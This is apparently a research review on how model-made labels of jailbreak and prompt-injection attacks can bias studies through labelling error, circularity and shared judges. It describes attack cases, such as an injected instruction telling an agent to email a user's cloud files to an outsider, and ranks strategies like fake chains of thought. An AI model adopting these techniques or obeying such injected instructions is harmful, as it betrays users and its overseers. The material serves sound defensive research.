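The most common safeguard is to present the prompt as quoted data. Chang and colleagues put their labelling instructions in one message and the case in another, and told the model never to follow the attack text. Damianakis and Psounis told their model to treat every record strictly as data to classify. These precautions are sensible and easy to add, but neither study reports labels made without them, so we don't know how much they help. Researchers could find out by labelling a sample both ways, or by including test prompts whose correct labels they know.

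Defences built for agents are less useful here. One that Chang and colleagues tested finds inserted instructions and removes them before the agent reads the text. It reduced successful attacks on Luna from 17.5% to 7.5% of the rewritten cases, but a labelling study can't use it because it would remove the text that needs a label.

A fixed output format, in which the model can return only the allowed labels, prevents poems and other unusable replies. The Hatebench researchers, for example, had to deal with 124 outputs on a second dataset that didn't match any allowed label. However, a strict format may also hide failures, because a model that has stopped following the labelling task must still return a label. Reviewers can use the one-sentence reasons that Chang and colleagues require to spot such cases. Their format has no option for "cannot tell", although the program around the model does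 mark cases that lack required information. Letting the model report that a text is unreadable would be better, as long as researchers count that answer separately from "no".

If a program decodes the text by rule, the labelling model doesn't have to, but this works only for encodings the program recognises. The program that Chang and colleagues used can write test attacks in ROT13, for example, but its automatic check doesn't recognise it. Researchers should also keep the original text, because they need it to label the encoding, even though they need the decoded version to label a persona.

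Logging refusals is the safeguard with the best direct evidence. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a model labelled how other models had responded to 100 requests, including whether they had complied. Its labels matched the agreed human labels in 95 cases, with a kappa of 0.86. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a model detected refusals better than keyword searches. The researchers then removed the refused posts to avoid biasing their results. This keeps refusals from being mistaken for edited posts, but it limits the findings to posts that the models did not refuse to edit.

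A better option is to have a person or another model label the refused prompts. The new coder may apply the codebook differently, which could look like a real difference between the refused prompts and the rest. Researchers can check for this by having the same coder also label a random sample of the prompts that the first model labelled.

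## How do labelling errors change a study's conclusions?

How much labelling errors distort a comparison depends mostly on whether they are related to the outcome. In most prompt studies, the outcome is whether the attack succeeded.

### Errors unrelated to success

Suppose a labelling model misses the same share of persona prompts among successful attacks as among failed ones, and its false alarms are spread just as evenly. Each labelled group is then a mixture of prompts with and without the feature. Let s₁ be the true success rate with the feature and s₀ the rate without it. P is the precision, and N is the negative predictive value, the share of "no" labels that are correct. The two groups succeed at these rates:

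labelled "yes": P × s₁ + (1 − P) × s₀

labelled "no": (1 − N) × s₁ + N × s₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed difference = (P + N − 1) × true difference

Any error makes the factor smaller than 1, so the gap shrinks. Statisticians call this attenuation. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, credits the result to work by Aigner in 1973 and points out that it hits rare groups hardest. The table shows a labelling model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, applied to a feature that raises success by 20 percentage points:

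| Share of prompts with the feature | Precision | Negative predictive value | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 16 points |
| 10% | 50% | 99% | 10 points |
| 2% | 16% | 99.8% | 3 points |

In the middle row, 100 of 1,000 prompts have the feature. The model finds 90 of them, but it also flags 90 of the other 900, so half of its positive labels are wrong and the gap halves.

A study that ranks features by their estimated effect will therefore tend to put common features above rare ones, even if their true effects are equal and the model labels them equally well. A gap of 3 points for a rare feature might reflect a weak effect, or a strong one with poor labels. Collecting more prompts doesn't distinguish the two, because it only makes the estimate of 3 more precise.

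### Errors related to success

The errors above only make a result conservative, and researchers sometimes defend imperfect labels on those grounds. But differential error can make an effect appear where none exists.

Suppose a study has 1,000 attack prompts, and 100 of them have a feature that doesn't affect success, so attacks succeed 20% of the time with or without it. The labelling model correctly flags 90% of the prompts that have the feature. Among the prompts without it, the model wrongly flags 15% of the successful attacks and 5% of the failed ones.

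| | Prompts | Labelled "yes" | Labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature, attack succeeded | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Feature, attack failed | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| No feature, attack succeeded | 180 | 27 | 153 |
| No feature, attack failed | 720 | 36 | 684 |

Of the 153 prompts labelled "yes", 45 (29%) succeed, compared with 155 (18%) of the other 847. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the researchers would report an 11-point effect with some confidence. The labels are 93% accurate, but *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that even labels with more than 90% accuracy can bias an analysis.

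Labelling errors can make personas look more effective than they are, even if the labelling model has no access to the attack results. This happens when the model wrongly labels prompts as containing a persona, and does so more often for the kind of prompt that tends to succeed, such as a long one.

Farahat gives an exact formula that covers both kinds of error. In terms of attack success, it is

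observed difference = (P + N − 1) × true difference + k₁ × (caught − missed) + k₀ × (false alarms − correct negatives)

The brackets contain differences in success rates. The first compares the feature prompts that the model caught with those it missed. The second compares the prompts it wrongly flagged with those it correctly left alone. The weights depend on the miss rate m and the false-positive rate f:

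k₁ = P × m + (1 − N) × (1 − m)

k₀ = (1 − P) × (1 − f) + N × f

In the example, the false alarms succeed 43% of the time and the correct negatives 18%. Multiplying this 25-point gap by the weight k₀, which is about 0.45, gives the 11 points that the researchers would report.

The formula also shows that misses can greatly distort the measured gap when the feature is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts assign a persona and succeed 40% of the time, against 20% for the rest. The labelling model raises no false alarms but misses half of the personas, and the missed prompts succeed 50% of the time, against 30% for the caught ones. This could happen if the missed personas were in encoded prompts that the target model could read and the labelling model couldn't. The group labelled as personas then succeeds 30% of the time and the other group 21.6%. The measured gap is about 8 points instead of the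 true 20, although every positive label is correct. If the misses had been random, the measured gap would have been about 19 points.

Farahat found this pattern in real data. A 7-billion-parameter model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not, and he estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The model rarely labelled a job as remote when it wasn't, but it missed 55% of the remote ones. It tended to catch short adverts that mentioned remote work near the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, further down. The long adverts were for better-paid jobs. The missed adverts lowered the estimated pay gap to about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction. About two-thirds of this bias arose because the missed adverts differed from the ones the model caught, and the rest came from the number it missed. When Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data,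 the usual 95% confidence interval never contained the true value.

Attack prompts vary in length, and a persona instruction can appear anywhere in them. A reviewer who checks only the prompts a model flagged would not notice the instructions it missed.

Errors in judging the outcome can have a similar effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using models to simulate people in behavioural research, gives an example where the errors average zero but still shift the comparison. Suppose an automated judge overstates the success rate by 2 points for persona prompts and understates it by 2 points for an equal number of other prompts. The overall success rate is correct, but the gap between the groups is 4 points too large.

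### Rankings of attack strategies

The ranking of 27 strategies by Dziemian and colleagues shows how much small errors can matter. The overall success rate was 3.2%, and the top three strategies were only slightly above it:

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate | 95% interval from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake chain of thought | 13,878 | 4.3% | 4.0% to 4.6% |
| Request to disable safety-oriented thoughts | 13,494 | 4.1% | 3.8% to 4.4% |
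| Offer of reward and punishment | 6,575 | 4.0% | 3.5% to 4.5% |

Sampling error alone makes the order of these three uncertain, and the intervals would be even wider if they accounted for repeated attempts by the same participants.

Labelling error adds about as much uncertainty again. If a strategy truly succeeds 4.3% of the time, but a quarter of its labels are wrong and the wrongly labelled attempts succeed at the average rate of 3.2%, its measured rate will be 0.75 × 4.3% + 0.25 × 3.2%, or about 4.0%. That would drop it from first place to third. The order can also reverse if precision varies between strategies. With 90% precision for the fake chain of thought and 60% for reward and punishment, the published figures would imply true rates of about 4.4% and 4.5%.

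The wrongly labelled attempts may not succeed at the average rate. Attacks on agents that use tools succeeded 4.8% of the time, and attacks on coding agents 2.5%. If most of the wrongly labelled attempts in the first example came from coding scenarios, the observed rate would be about 3.9%.

The bottom of the ranking is more reliable than the top. "Redefine real words" succeeded in 1.9% of 34,273 attempts, far below the average of 3.2%. Random labelling errors would have pulled its rate up towards the average, so the true rate is probably even lower, unless the errors were related to success. It is reasonable to conclude that this strategy did worse than most in the competition, but not that a fake chain of thought did best.

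### One template, hundreds of rows

One misread template in the data of Pan and colleagues can put 350 rows in the wrong group. Suppose ten of their 100 templates describe a positive character. Nine of them succeed 35% of the time and one succeeds 85% of the time, for an average of 40%. The other 90 templates average 25%, so the true gap is 15 points. If the labelling model misses the character in the most successful template, the measured gap falls to about 9 points, even though 99% of the labels are right. A standard confidence interval that counts all 35,000 rows as independent would run from about 8 to 11 points and exclude the true gap.

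Reused templates can distort a competition's ranking of strategies in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that presented the situation as a simulation. The strategy "frame as simulation, game, or fictional context" covers 9,263 attempts and has a success rate of 3.7%. Suppose the participant also made 200 failed attempts with the same template, and the labelling model had misread the template and put all 263 attempts under another strategy. The simulation strategy's success rate would then have been 3.1%, and its rank would have fallen from about seventh to about 23rd.

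Researchers can account for repeated templates by calculating intervals that treat each template as one unit. Those intervals would be wider but still centred on the wrong value.

### When features occur together

Attack prompts often combine features, so researchers use regression to estimate the effect of each one while holding the others fixed. If the labels are noisy, the regression can attribute one feature's effect to another.

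Suppose half of 1,000 prompts assign a persona, which raises the success rate from 20% to 40%. A commanding tone has no effect, but 80% of the persona prompts have one, compared with 20% of the others. The labelling model always gets the tone right and mislabels a random 20% of the prompts for persona. These are the success rates the researchers would expect to see:

| | Commanding tone | Other tone |
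|---|---|---|
| Labelled as persona | 39% | 30% |
| Labelled as no persona | 30% | 21% |

Commanding prompts and prompts labelled as assigning a persona each seem to do about 9 points better when the other feature is held fixed. A regression would therefore estimate equal effects for the two features, although the true effect is 0 points for tone and 20 for persona. Tone appears to matter because some persona labels are wrong, and among prompts with the same label, the commanding ones are more likely to assign a persona.

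If a feature that a program measures exactly, such as length, is correlated with one that a model labels poorly, some of the poorly labelled feature's effect will be attributed to the exactly measured one. A finding that length matters more than persuasion may therefore just mean that length is easier to measure.

Labelling errors can add false arrows to causal graphs for the same reason. Many methods for estimating these graphs draw an arrow from a feature to the outcome only if the two remain associated once other features are held fixed. In the example above, such a method would draw a false arrow from tone to success. It could also make an indirect cause look direct. In the graph of Pan and colleagues, one path runs from lexical richness to the amount of background information and then to harmful answers. If the labels for background information were noisy, holding them fixed would not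 fully block this path, and the method could draw a direct arrow from richness to harmful answers.

Pan and colleagues compared their graph with two produced by standard algorithms. The three graphs had 174, 213 and 381 connections, with each smaller graph contained in the next. This is some evidence that the shared connections don't result from the choice of algorithm. The comparison does little to test the labels, because all three algorithms used the same ones.

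Their results also list "positive character" among the leading direct causes of harmful answers, warnings and refusals. This could be correct, since a feature may make one response more likely and another less likely. But the same pattern might appear if the label partly tracked how elaborate a prompt is.

### How often conclusions change in practice

These examples show how labelling errors can change a study's conclusions, but not how often they do. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. It uses "LLM hacking" to mean reaching wrong conclusions because of how researchers set up a labelling model, whether by accident or on purpose. The term is modelled on p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

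The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 realistic hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if the test showed a significant difference that was absent with human labels, missed one that was present, or showed one in the opposite direction.

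The label is the outcome in these tests but the predictor in most prompt studies. This makes little difference for a simple comparison of two yes-or-no variables, because a test of association works the same way whichever one is the outcome.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of wrong conclusions | 31% | 50% | 53% |
| Finds a difference when human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
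| Misses a difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reverses a difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |

The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. The strongest models were wrong about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, hardly better than random labels.

The second row is the most worrying because GPT-4o produced as many false differences as the small model, even though it missed far fewer real ones. Errors unrelated to the groups being compared should rarely create a difference, as the random labels show, so many of the models' errors were probably related to the groups.

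Some of these wrong conclusions reflect only small differences in results. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's give 0.04, the study counts this as a false positive, although the two results are almost the same. Error rates approached 70% near the 0.05 threshold, but they were also high well away from it, and Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. They also treated the human labels as correct, after removing texts on which the annotators disagreed. Mistakes in those labels could make the estimates too high or too low.

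Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, it often got the size wrong. GPT-4o's estimates were off by about 40% on average. High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between human annotators didn't predict which tasks were safe. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and on how a text frames an issue. Labelling persuasion or manipulation seems closer to the ideology and framing tasks than to detecting humour.

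### Prompt wording and deliberate misuse

Baumann and colleagues also examined what predicts a wrong conclusion. The task accounted for 21% of the variation they could explain, the model's accuracy on the task for 8%, and the style of the labelling prompt (whether it included examples, and how detailed it was) for less than 1%.

Researchers still have reason to word prompts carefully, because the analysis held accuracy fixed and so left out any benefit from a prompt making the labels more accurate. All the predictors together explained only 15% of the variation in errors, so most of what makes a particular conclusion wrong remains unknown.

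Prompt wording matters much more when someone wants a particular answer. Each task had about 90 to 126 combinations of model and prompt. When there was no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one for 94% of hypotheses. When there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. With only the seven best models, someone could still invent a difference in about 70% of cases and hide one in 68%.

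Detailed labelling prompts are not much safer than short ones on average, but for almost any hypothesis, some combination of prompt and model will give the wrong answer. A researcher could find such a combination innocently by revising the labelling prompt until the results look sensible. Readers of a jailbreak study that reports only one model and one prompt can't tell whether this happened. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis and publishing the results from all of them.

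### What the remedies achieved

The study tested 21 remedies, all of which used some human labels. They differed in which texts people labelled and in how the researchers chose the model and combined its labels with the human ones.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false positives at 30% to 38%, because most of the data still had the model's errors. Discarding the model's labels and analysing only 100 human ones reduced false positives to about 10%, but a sample of 100 can reveal only large differences and will miss many real ones.

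Statistical corrections, which use the human labels to estimate and remove the model's errors, produced fewer false positives. One of them reached the intended false-positive rate of 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections missed real differences much more often than mixing the labels did, by up to 60 percentage points.

With 1,000 human labels, using them alone worked best on average, with an overall error rate of about 20%. Using the human labels to pick the most accurate model for each task lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

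The choice between remedies depends on which mistake would do more harm. A team that wants to report a new cause of jailbreaks should worry most about false positives. A team screening for features that a defence should cover may prefer some false alarms to missing a real weakness.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

Even the strongest models in this study, GPT-4o and open models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, are now old, and nobody seems to have fully repeated the study with the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably make fewer errors, so 31% is not a good estimate of today's risk. But the comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, which included GPT-5.5, suggests that newer models still label some clear texts differently from people.

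A more accurate annotator can produce a more biased estimate. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug trial in which an annotator reads patients' notes for side effects. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. An annotator who was right 85% of the time, with random errors, produced an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were right about 94% of the time. One produced an estimate of 0.37 because it missed more side effects in patients on the drug, and the other produced 1.43 because it missed more in the comparison group.

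They then relabelled the texts from two published studies with eight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 3. The first study was a trial of a reading programme in 30 American schools. When humans scored the pupils' essays, the programme's estimated effect was 0.44. All eight models' scores also indicated that the programme worked, but their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores best matched the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

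The second study, of economic news on Russian state television, originally found that reports were more likely to mention Russian officials when the news was good. Some models' labels reproduced this result, but labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. Deciding whether a report credits an official requires a lot of interpretation, as does labelling an attacker's strategy.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, studied a problem closer to prompt research, because the label was the predictor. They had five models, including the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, label financial headlines as good or bad news for a company, with nine prompts per model, and used the labels to predict the company's share price. Changing the model or the prompt changed the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction. Part of this variation may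 come from older models, since the five included GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They also prove that unless the labels agree perfectly with the intended measurement, some analyses could be biased. A better model makes a large bias less likely, but researchers still need to know which prompts it mislabels.

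## When does labelling by a model become circular?

A finding is circular when the labels and the outcome depend on each other in a way that would produce the finding even if it were false. Suppose researchers show a labelling model each attack along with its outcome, and the model tends to label the successful ones persuasive. Attacks labelled persuasive will then have a higher success rate in the data, even if persuasion doesn't help attacks succeed.

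Independent evidence can reveal an ordinary labelling error, but a circular design is harder to detect because the check often has the same error. It helps to ask what the study would have reported if the feature had no effect, or if the prompts didn't have the feature at all.

### Finding the categories a model proposed

In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini models proposed and condensed the attack strategies, and the researchers edited the list down to 27. Each attempt was then labelled with about four of them. This may not show that the list describes the attacks well, because the strategies are broad and a model might find several of them in almost any text that tries to persuade.

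The success rates are less circular than the list of strategies. If the tagging model wasn't shown which attacks had succeeded, the outcomes couldn't directly influence its labels. The bias comes from techniques the model doesn't detect. These get no category, so attempts that use them are labelled as other strategies, and their successes are counted towards those strategies' rates.

For example, suppose a tenth of the attempts under some strategy use an unrecognised technique that succeeds 10% of the time. If the other attempts succeed 3.6% of the time, the strategy's measured success rate will be about 4.2%. The rates in this ranking are so close together that the difference would lift the strategy from the middle to near the top.

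Researchers can avoid this circularity by reading a random sample of attacks and writing their own categories before they see the model's. They can also apply the finished list to harmless emails and web pages. If the model finds three strategies in a typical harmless email, finding four in an attack is weak evidence that those strategies distinguish attacks from ordinary text.

### Model-written prompts checked by a related model

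Chang and colleagues wanted attacks that state a condition, stay on the user's topic and change only the content of the agent's work. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 40 existing cases to have all three properties, using the same definitions and decision rules as their labelling pipeline. The pipeline then checked the new cases, accepting 35 on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts. Chang and colleagues don't name the model that did the checking or report any human check of the new cases.

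A high acceptance rate can mean that the writing model produced the requested property or that both models misapplied the rules in the same way. Suppose the writing model produces the requested property in 70% of cases. A checking model that makes independent errors in 10% of cases would accept 66% of them, and about 95% of the accepted cases would be correct. A checking model that makes all the same errors as the writing model, and no others, would accept every case, but only 70% would be correct.

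One published example shows how labelling could become circular. A user asks an agent who is invited to a networking event, and the attack is an instruction to email all the user's cloud files to an outsider. To make this attack on-topic, GPT-5.6 Terra kept the whole instruction and added a request to include the guests' email addresses. The new version arguably satisfies the written rule, which requires only one of the attack's objectives to concern the user's task, but many readers would still call stealing the files off-topic. GPT-5.6 Terra had instructions to make the smallest change that satisfied the rule, and a checking model with the same rule is unlikely to reject the result.

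The rewritten attacks succeeded more often than the originals against GPT-5.6 Luna. A shared misreading would make the description of the attacks wrong, though the successes would still be real. Chang and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive, partly because the user's task and the attacker's goal could also change. Success also rose on two models outside the GPT-5.6 family, from 5% to 25% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% on GPT-4o mini, so the increase doesn't depend on the writer and the target coming from the same family.

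Research on how models judge quality gives some reason to worry about related models. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 tended to score their own news summaries above others that people considered equally good. When they trained models to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries grew as they got better at recognising them.

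The bias can also pass from one model to another. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained small "student" models on text written by larger ones, then had the larger models judge the students' answers. The judges favoured students trained on their own text. They also favoured students trained on text from a different model in the same family as the judge.

These results don't show how often a model would mislabel a persona. A model choosing the better of two summaries can prefer a familiar style, but a yes-or-no question about a persona leaves less room for preference. The risk of bias is greater when a model decides whether a related model's text meets a description, because familiar phrasing might make it more likely to say yes.

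Human labels can remove this circularity if the labellers see the new prompts mixed in with the originals and don't know which are which. Even if they found no errors in 40 new prompts, the true error rate could be as high as about 9%, so a larger set would be better.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used a stronger check in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares how well leading models resist jailbreaks. A DeepSeek model wrote 180 technical requests that were meant to be harmful. Three models from other developers rated the requests, then two human experts independently rated all of them. The experts disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, including whether they had legitimate uses. A check by models alone could have hidden that ambiguity.

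### One model in several roles

Pan and colleagues used GPT-4o to label features and also as a target model. A language model they don't name judged the responses. The judging prompt included the attack as well as the response, so the judge read the wording whose effect the study was trying to measure.

If one model labels the features and judges the responses, the same misreading can affect both. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 300 assign a persona, which has no effect, and attacks succeed 20% of the time. Another 100 prompts are melodramatic but assign no persona. The model mistakes all 100 for persona prompts, and its reaction to the melodrama also leads it to count 40 of their failed attacks as successes. These are the success rates the researchers would see:

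| | Labelled as persona | Labelled as no persona |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 prompts cause both kinds of error | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| The 40 judging errors are spread evenly over all prompts | 96 of 400 (24%) | 144 of 600 (24%) |

Both rows contain the same number of errors, but only the first shows a false effect.

A subtler problem is that when the target model is also the labeller, its labels may reflect how it reads a prompt, which would make features look more important for that target than for others. Pan and colleagues could test this by re-estimating the graph without the GPT-4o attempts. The competition has a milder version of the same problem, because Gemini models tagged the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a target. Roughly a fifth of all successful attacks were against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the ranking could be affected if the labellers tend to detect wording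 that works on Gemini models.

A judge might also be lenient towards models from its own company. Timm and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to judge responses from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Human reviewers checked 100 GPT-5.5 responses and first marked five as successful jailbreaks, all of which the judge had labelled unsuccessful. A second, blind review then reclassified all five as unsuccessful. The final labels therefore show no favouritism, but because they include no successful GPT-5.5 jailbreaks, they can't be used to estimate how many the judge misses. Such leniency is unlikely to explain the leaderboard's main result, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

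Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly, because models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

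This evidence is closer to feature labelling than the research on preferences is, because a labelling model also chooses from a fixed set of answers. But the 60% figure comes from test questions with known answers, and it could be higher or lower for labels of tone or strategy. The evidence also doesn't show that the shared errors are related to attack success, as they would have to be to create a false effect.

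A better way to avoid circularity is to measure the outcome without a model that reads the attack. In 39 of the 41 competition scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In 32 of those, a language model also judged whether the agent's reply concealed the attack, and the other two scenarios relied on that judge alone. The judge saw the conversation without the injected text, so the attack's wording couldn't influence it directly, although the agent might repeat some of that wording in its reply.

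Researchers can also avoid labelling features with a model by building the prompts themselves. Timm and colleagues randomly combined known techniques into 1,000 test prompts, so they already knew which techniques each prompt contained. They then compared success rates with and without each technique. The judge could still make more mistakes on some techniques than on others. The human check breaks down the judge's errors by subject and by target model, but a study of prompt features would need them broken down by technique.

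### Labels made with knowledge of the outcome

After estimating their causal graph, Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o explain individual jailbreaks. They gave it the prompt, the response, its type and the relevant paths from the graph, and asked which details of the prompt led to the response. In the published example, GPT-4o attributes the result to features such as "Task Difficulty" and "Command Tone", which appear in the paths it received. Without the graph, it describes the same prompt in ordinary language.

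Pan and colleagues see GPT-4o's explanations of jailbreaks as a sign that their graph gives deeper insight. But GPT-4o would probably have matched the prompt to whatever features it received, so the explanations are no evidence that the graph is right. Pan and colleagues could test this with the graph they also trained on shuffled data. If GPT-4o explains the same jailbreaks just as convincingly with the shuffled graph, its explanations are little evidence of what causes the jailbreaks.

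This kind of circularity can also affect the labels themselves. One dimension Chang and colleagues label is whether an attack leaves the user's task intact. An agent may fail at the task because it is weak, and a labeller who saw that failure might call the attack disruptive. Disruptive attacks would then appear common against weak agents. Chang and colleagues avoid this by labelling what the attack is designed to do and recording the agent's behaviour separately.

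Researchers can introduce the same problem by choosing which attacks to examine. Dziemian and colleagues looked for "universal" attack templates by grouping similar texts, but they included only successful attacks. Attacks in the largest group worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, so the template can work widely, but showing that it works more often than others would require counting failed attacks too.

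A labelling model's training data may include information about the outcome even when nobody provides it to the model. Pan and colleagues took some of their 100 templates from public sources, and the training data might contain a famous jailbreak along with comments on how well it worked. The model could then label the prompt based on its reputation, for example by calling it manipulative because people describe it that way. None of the studies discussed here measures how often this happens.

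Researchers can prevent the direct form of circularity by giving the labelling model only the prompt and the context it needs. To test for recognition, they can reword a famous attack and remove well-known names while keeping the feature unchanged. The label should stay the same. Timm and colleagues wrote new versions of public techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the exact originals. These new versions should also be harder for a labelling model to recognise.

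### Reviewing only the disputed labels

Researchers often save time by having people recheck only the labels on which a person and a model disagree. This can correct mistakes, but it misses any that the person and the model both made.

*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used this method to build a test set for safety filters. Three people labelled each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs, and the majority decided the label. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, 0.50 on whether a response was harmful and 0.72 on whether the model had refused. The researchers then had GPT-4 label the same pairs and inspected those where its label differed from the majority's.

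They also used the test set to compare GPT-4 with other filters, including their own WildGuard model, whose training data they had filtered using GPT-4's labels. They rechecked only the test labels that differed from GPT-4's, so any corrections would tend to raise GPT-4's score, and probably the scores of models that make similar judgements.

A separate audit of the training data had a better design because its selection of items didn't favour GPT-4. Rao and colleagues sampled 500 items that GPT-4 had labelled and collected human labels for them, whether or not anyone had disputed GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 92% of items for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful responses. The human labellers could still have made the same mistakes as GPT-4.

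In the leaderboard study, people labelled 600 responses, and the automated judge's labels matched theirs on 516, or 86%. Reviewers then relabelled only the 84 disputed responses, without seeing the earlier labels. Their new labels matched the judge's on 18, which raised agreement to 89%. The judge's measured miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, and its false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%.

Agreement could only rise or stay the same, because nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which the first labeller and the judge had agreed. If rechecking had changed the labels on 3.5% of those, it would have cancelled the gain. A second team of equal skill that relabelled all 600 responses would probably agree with the judge about as often as the first team did.

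The review probably did improve the human labels. But better labels can give a *less* accurate picture of the model, as this hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts shows:

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Person and model agree, both right | 850 | 850 |
| Person and model agree, both wrong | 50 | 50 |
| They disagree, and the model is right | 40 | 40 |
| They disagree, and the person is right | 60 | 60 |
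| Human labels that are correct | 91% | 95% |
| Model's measured accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Model's true accuracy | 89% | 89% |

The agreement and disagreement rows describe the original labels. The review corrects all 40 human mistakes among the disputed prompts but none of the 50 mistakes that the human and the model share. The accuracy of the human labels rises by four points, but the error in the model's measured accuracy grows from one point to five.

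Both studies concern harm, refusal and compliance, not persona or tone, so their figures don't apply to prompt features. The same limitation still applies, because nobody will review a prompt if a person and a model both mistake its flattery for manipulation.

To find shared mistakes, reviewers should also relabel a random sample of the undisputed prompts, mixed with the disputed ones so that they can't tell which are which. The reviewers may make the same mistakes, so prompts with a deliberately inserted feature are still the stronger test.

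### When sharing a model does no harm

A study that uses one model, such as GPT-4o, for several tasks can still reach a sound conclusion if the model's labelling errors are unrelated to the measured outcome, because such errors rarely create a false effect. Using three unrelated models doesn't rule out a false effect, since all three could mislabel the same successful prompts.

Some of the evidence from Pan and colleagues also doesn't rest on the original labels alone. They trained a model to rewrite prompts to strengthen the features marked as causes in their graph. On one target model, success rose from 23.7% to 28.0%, compared with at most 24.7% when they only padded the prompts to a similar length. We would have little reason to expect this gain if the graph had come entirely from circular labelling.

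The test is weaker evidence about which feature caused the gain. In one example, the rewriting model was supposed to add a task step and added an instruction about how the answer should end. That might count as a step, but it also changes the answer's format. Pan and colleagues report no check that the rewriting changed only the intended feature. On Llama 3 the gain was also small, from 14.3% to 15.1%.

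Researchers may also want to measure the model's own reading of a prompt. For example, a company that uses GPT-4o to screen prompts may want to know whether the prompts that GPT-4o labels as commanding are more likely to be successful attacks. The labels then only have to predict success on new prompts, even if people would disagree with them, and GPT-4o must assign them without access to the outcomes.

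The finding would then be about prompts that GPT-4o labels as commanding, and the researchers should describe it that way. It wouldn't show that a commanding tone causes jailbreaks, even when GPT-4o is also the target model, because a model's answer to a question about tone may not reflect what in the prompt affected its behaviour.

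## Can a small set of human labels correct the results?

Researchers can use a sample of 500 human-labelled prompts to measure how far a labelling model's errors have shifted a result, and then remove the shift. Many teams can afford to have people label that many prompts, but few can afford 10,000. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced one way to make this correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced another, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*.

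In both methods, the model labels every prompt and people label a random sample. The researchers estimate the model's average error from the sample and subtract it from the result for the whole collection.

Neither method assumes anything about the model's errors, which can be large, one-sided or related to attack success. But the researchers must know each prompt's chance of being sampled, and that chance can't be zero. Having people label only the prompts on which several models disagree breaks this condition, because the other prompts could never be chosen.

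### Correcting a share

The simplest result to correct is the share of prompts with a feature. If 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", then

corrected share = model's share in all prompts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 12% of 10,000 prompts as having a feature. People then label a random 500 of them. In this sample, the model wrongly marked the feature as present in 4% of prompts and missed it in another 1%. The human labels therefore average 3 percentage points lower than the model's, which corrects the overall share from 12% to 9%.

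The corrected estimate is 9%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. The 500 human labels alone would give the same estimate with a margin of 2.5 points, and it would take about 800 human labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The correction is more precise because the human labels are needed only to estimate the model's errors, and the model labeled 95% of the prompts correctly.

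The same calculation can be done prompt by prompt, by giving each one an adjusted label:

adjusted label = model label + (sampled ÷ probability) × (human label − model label)

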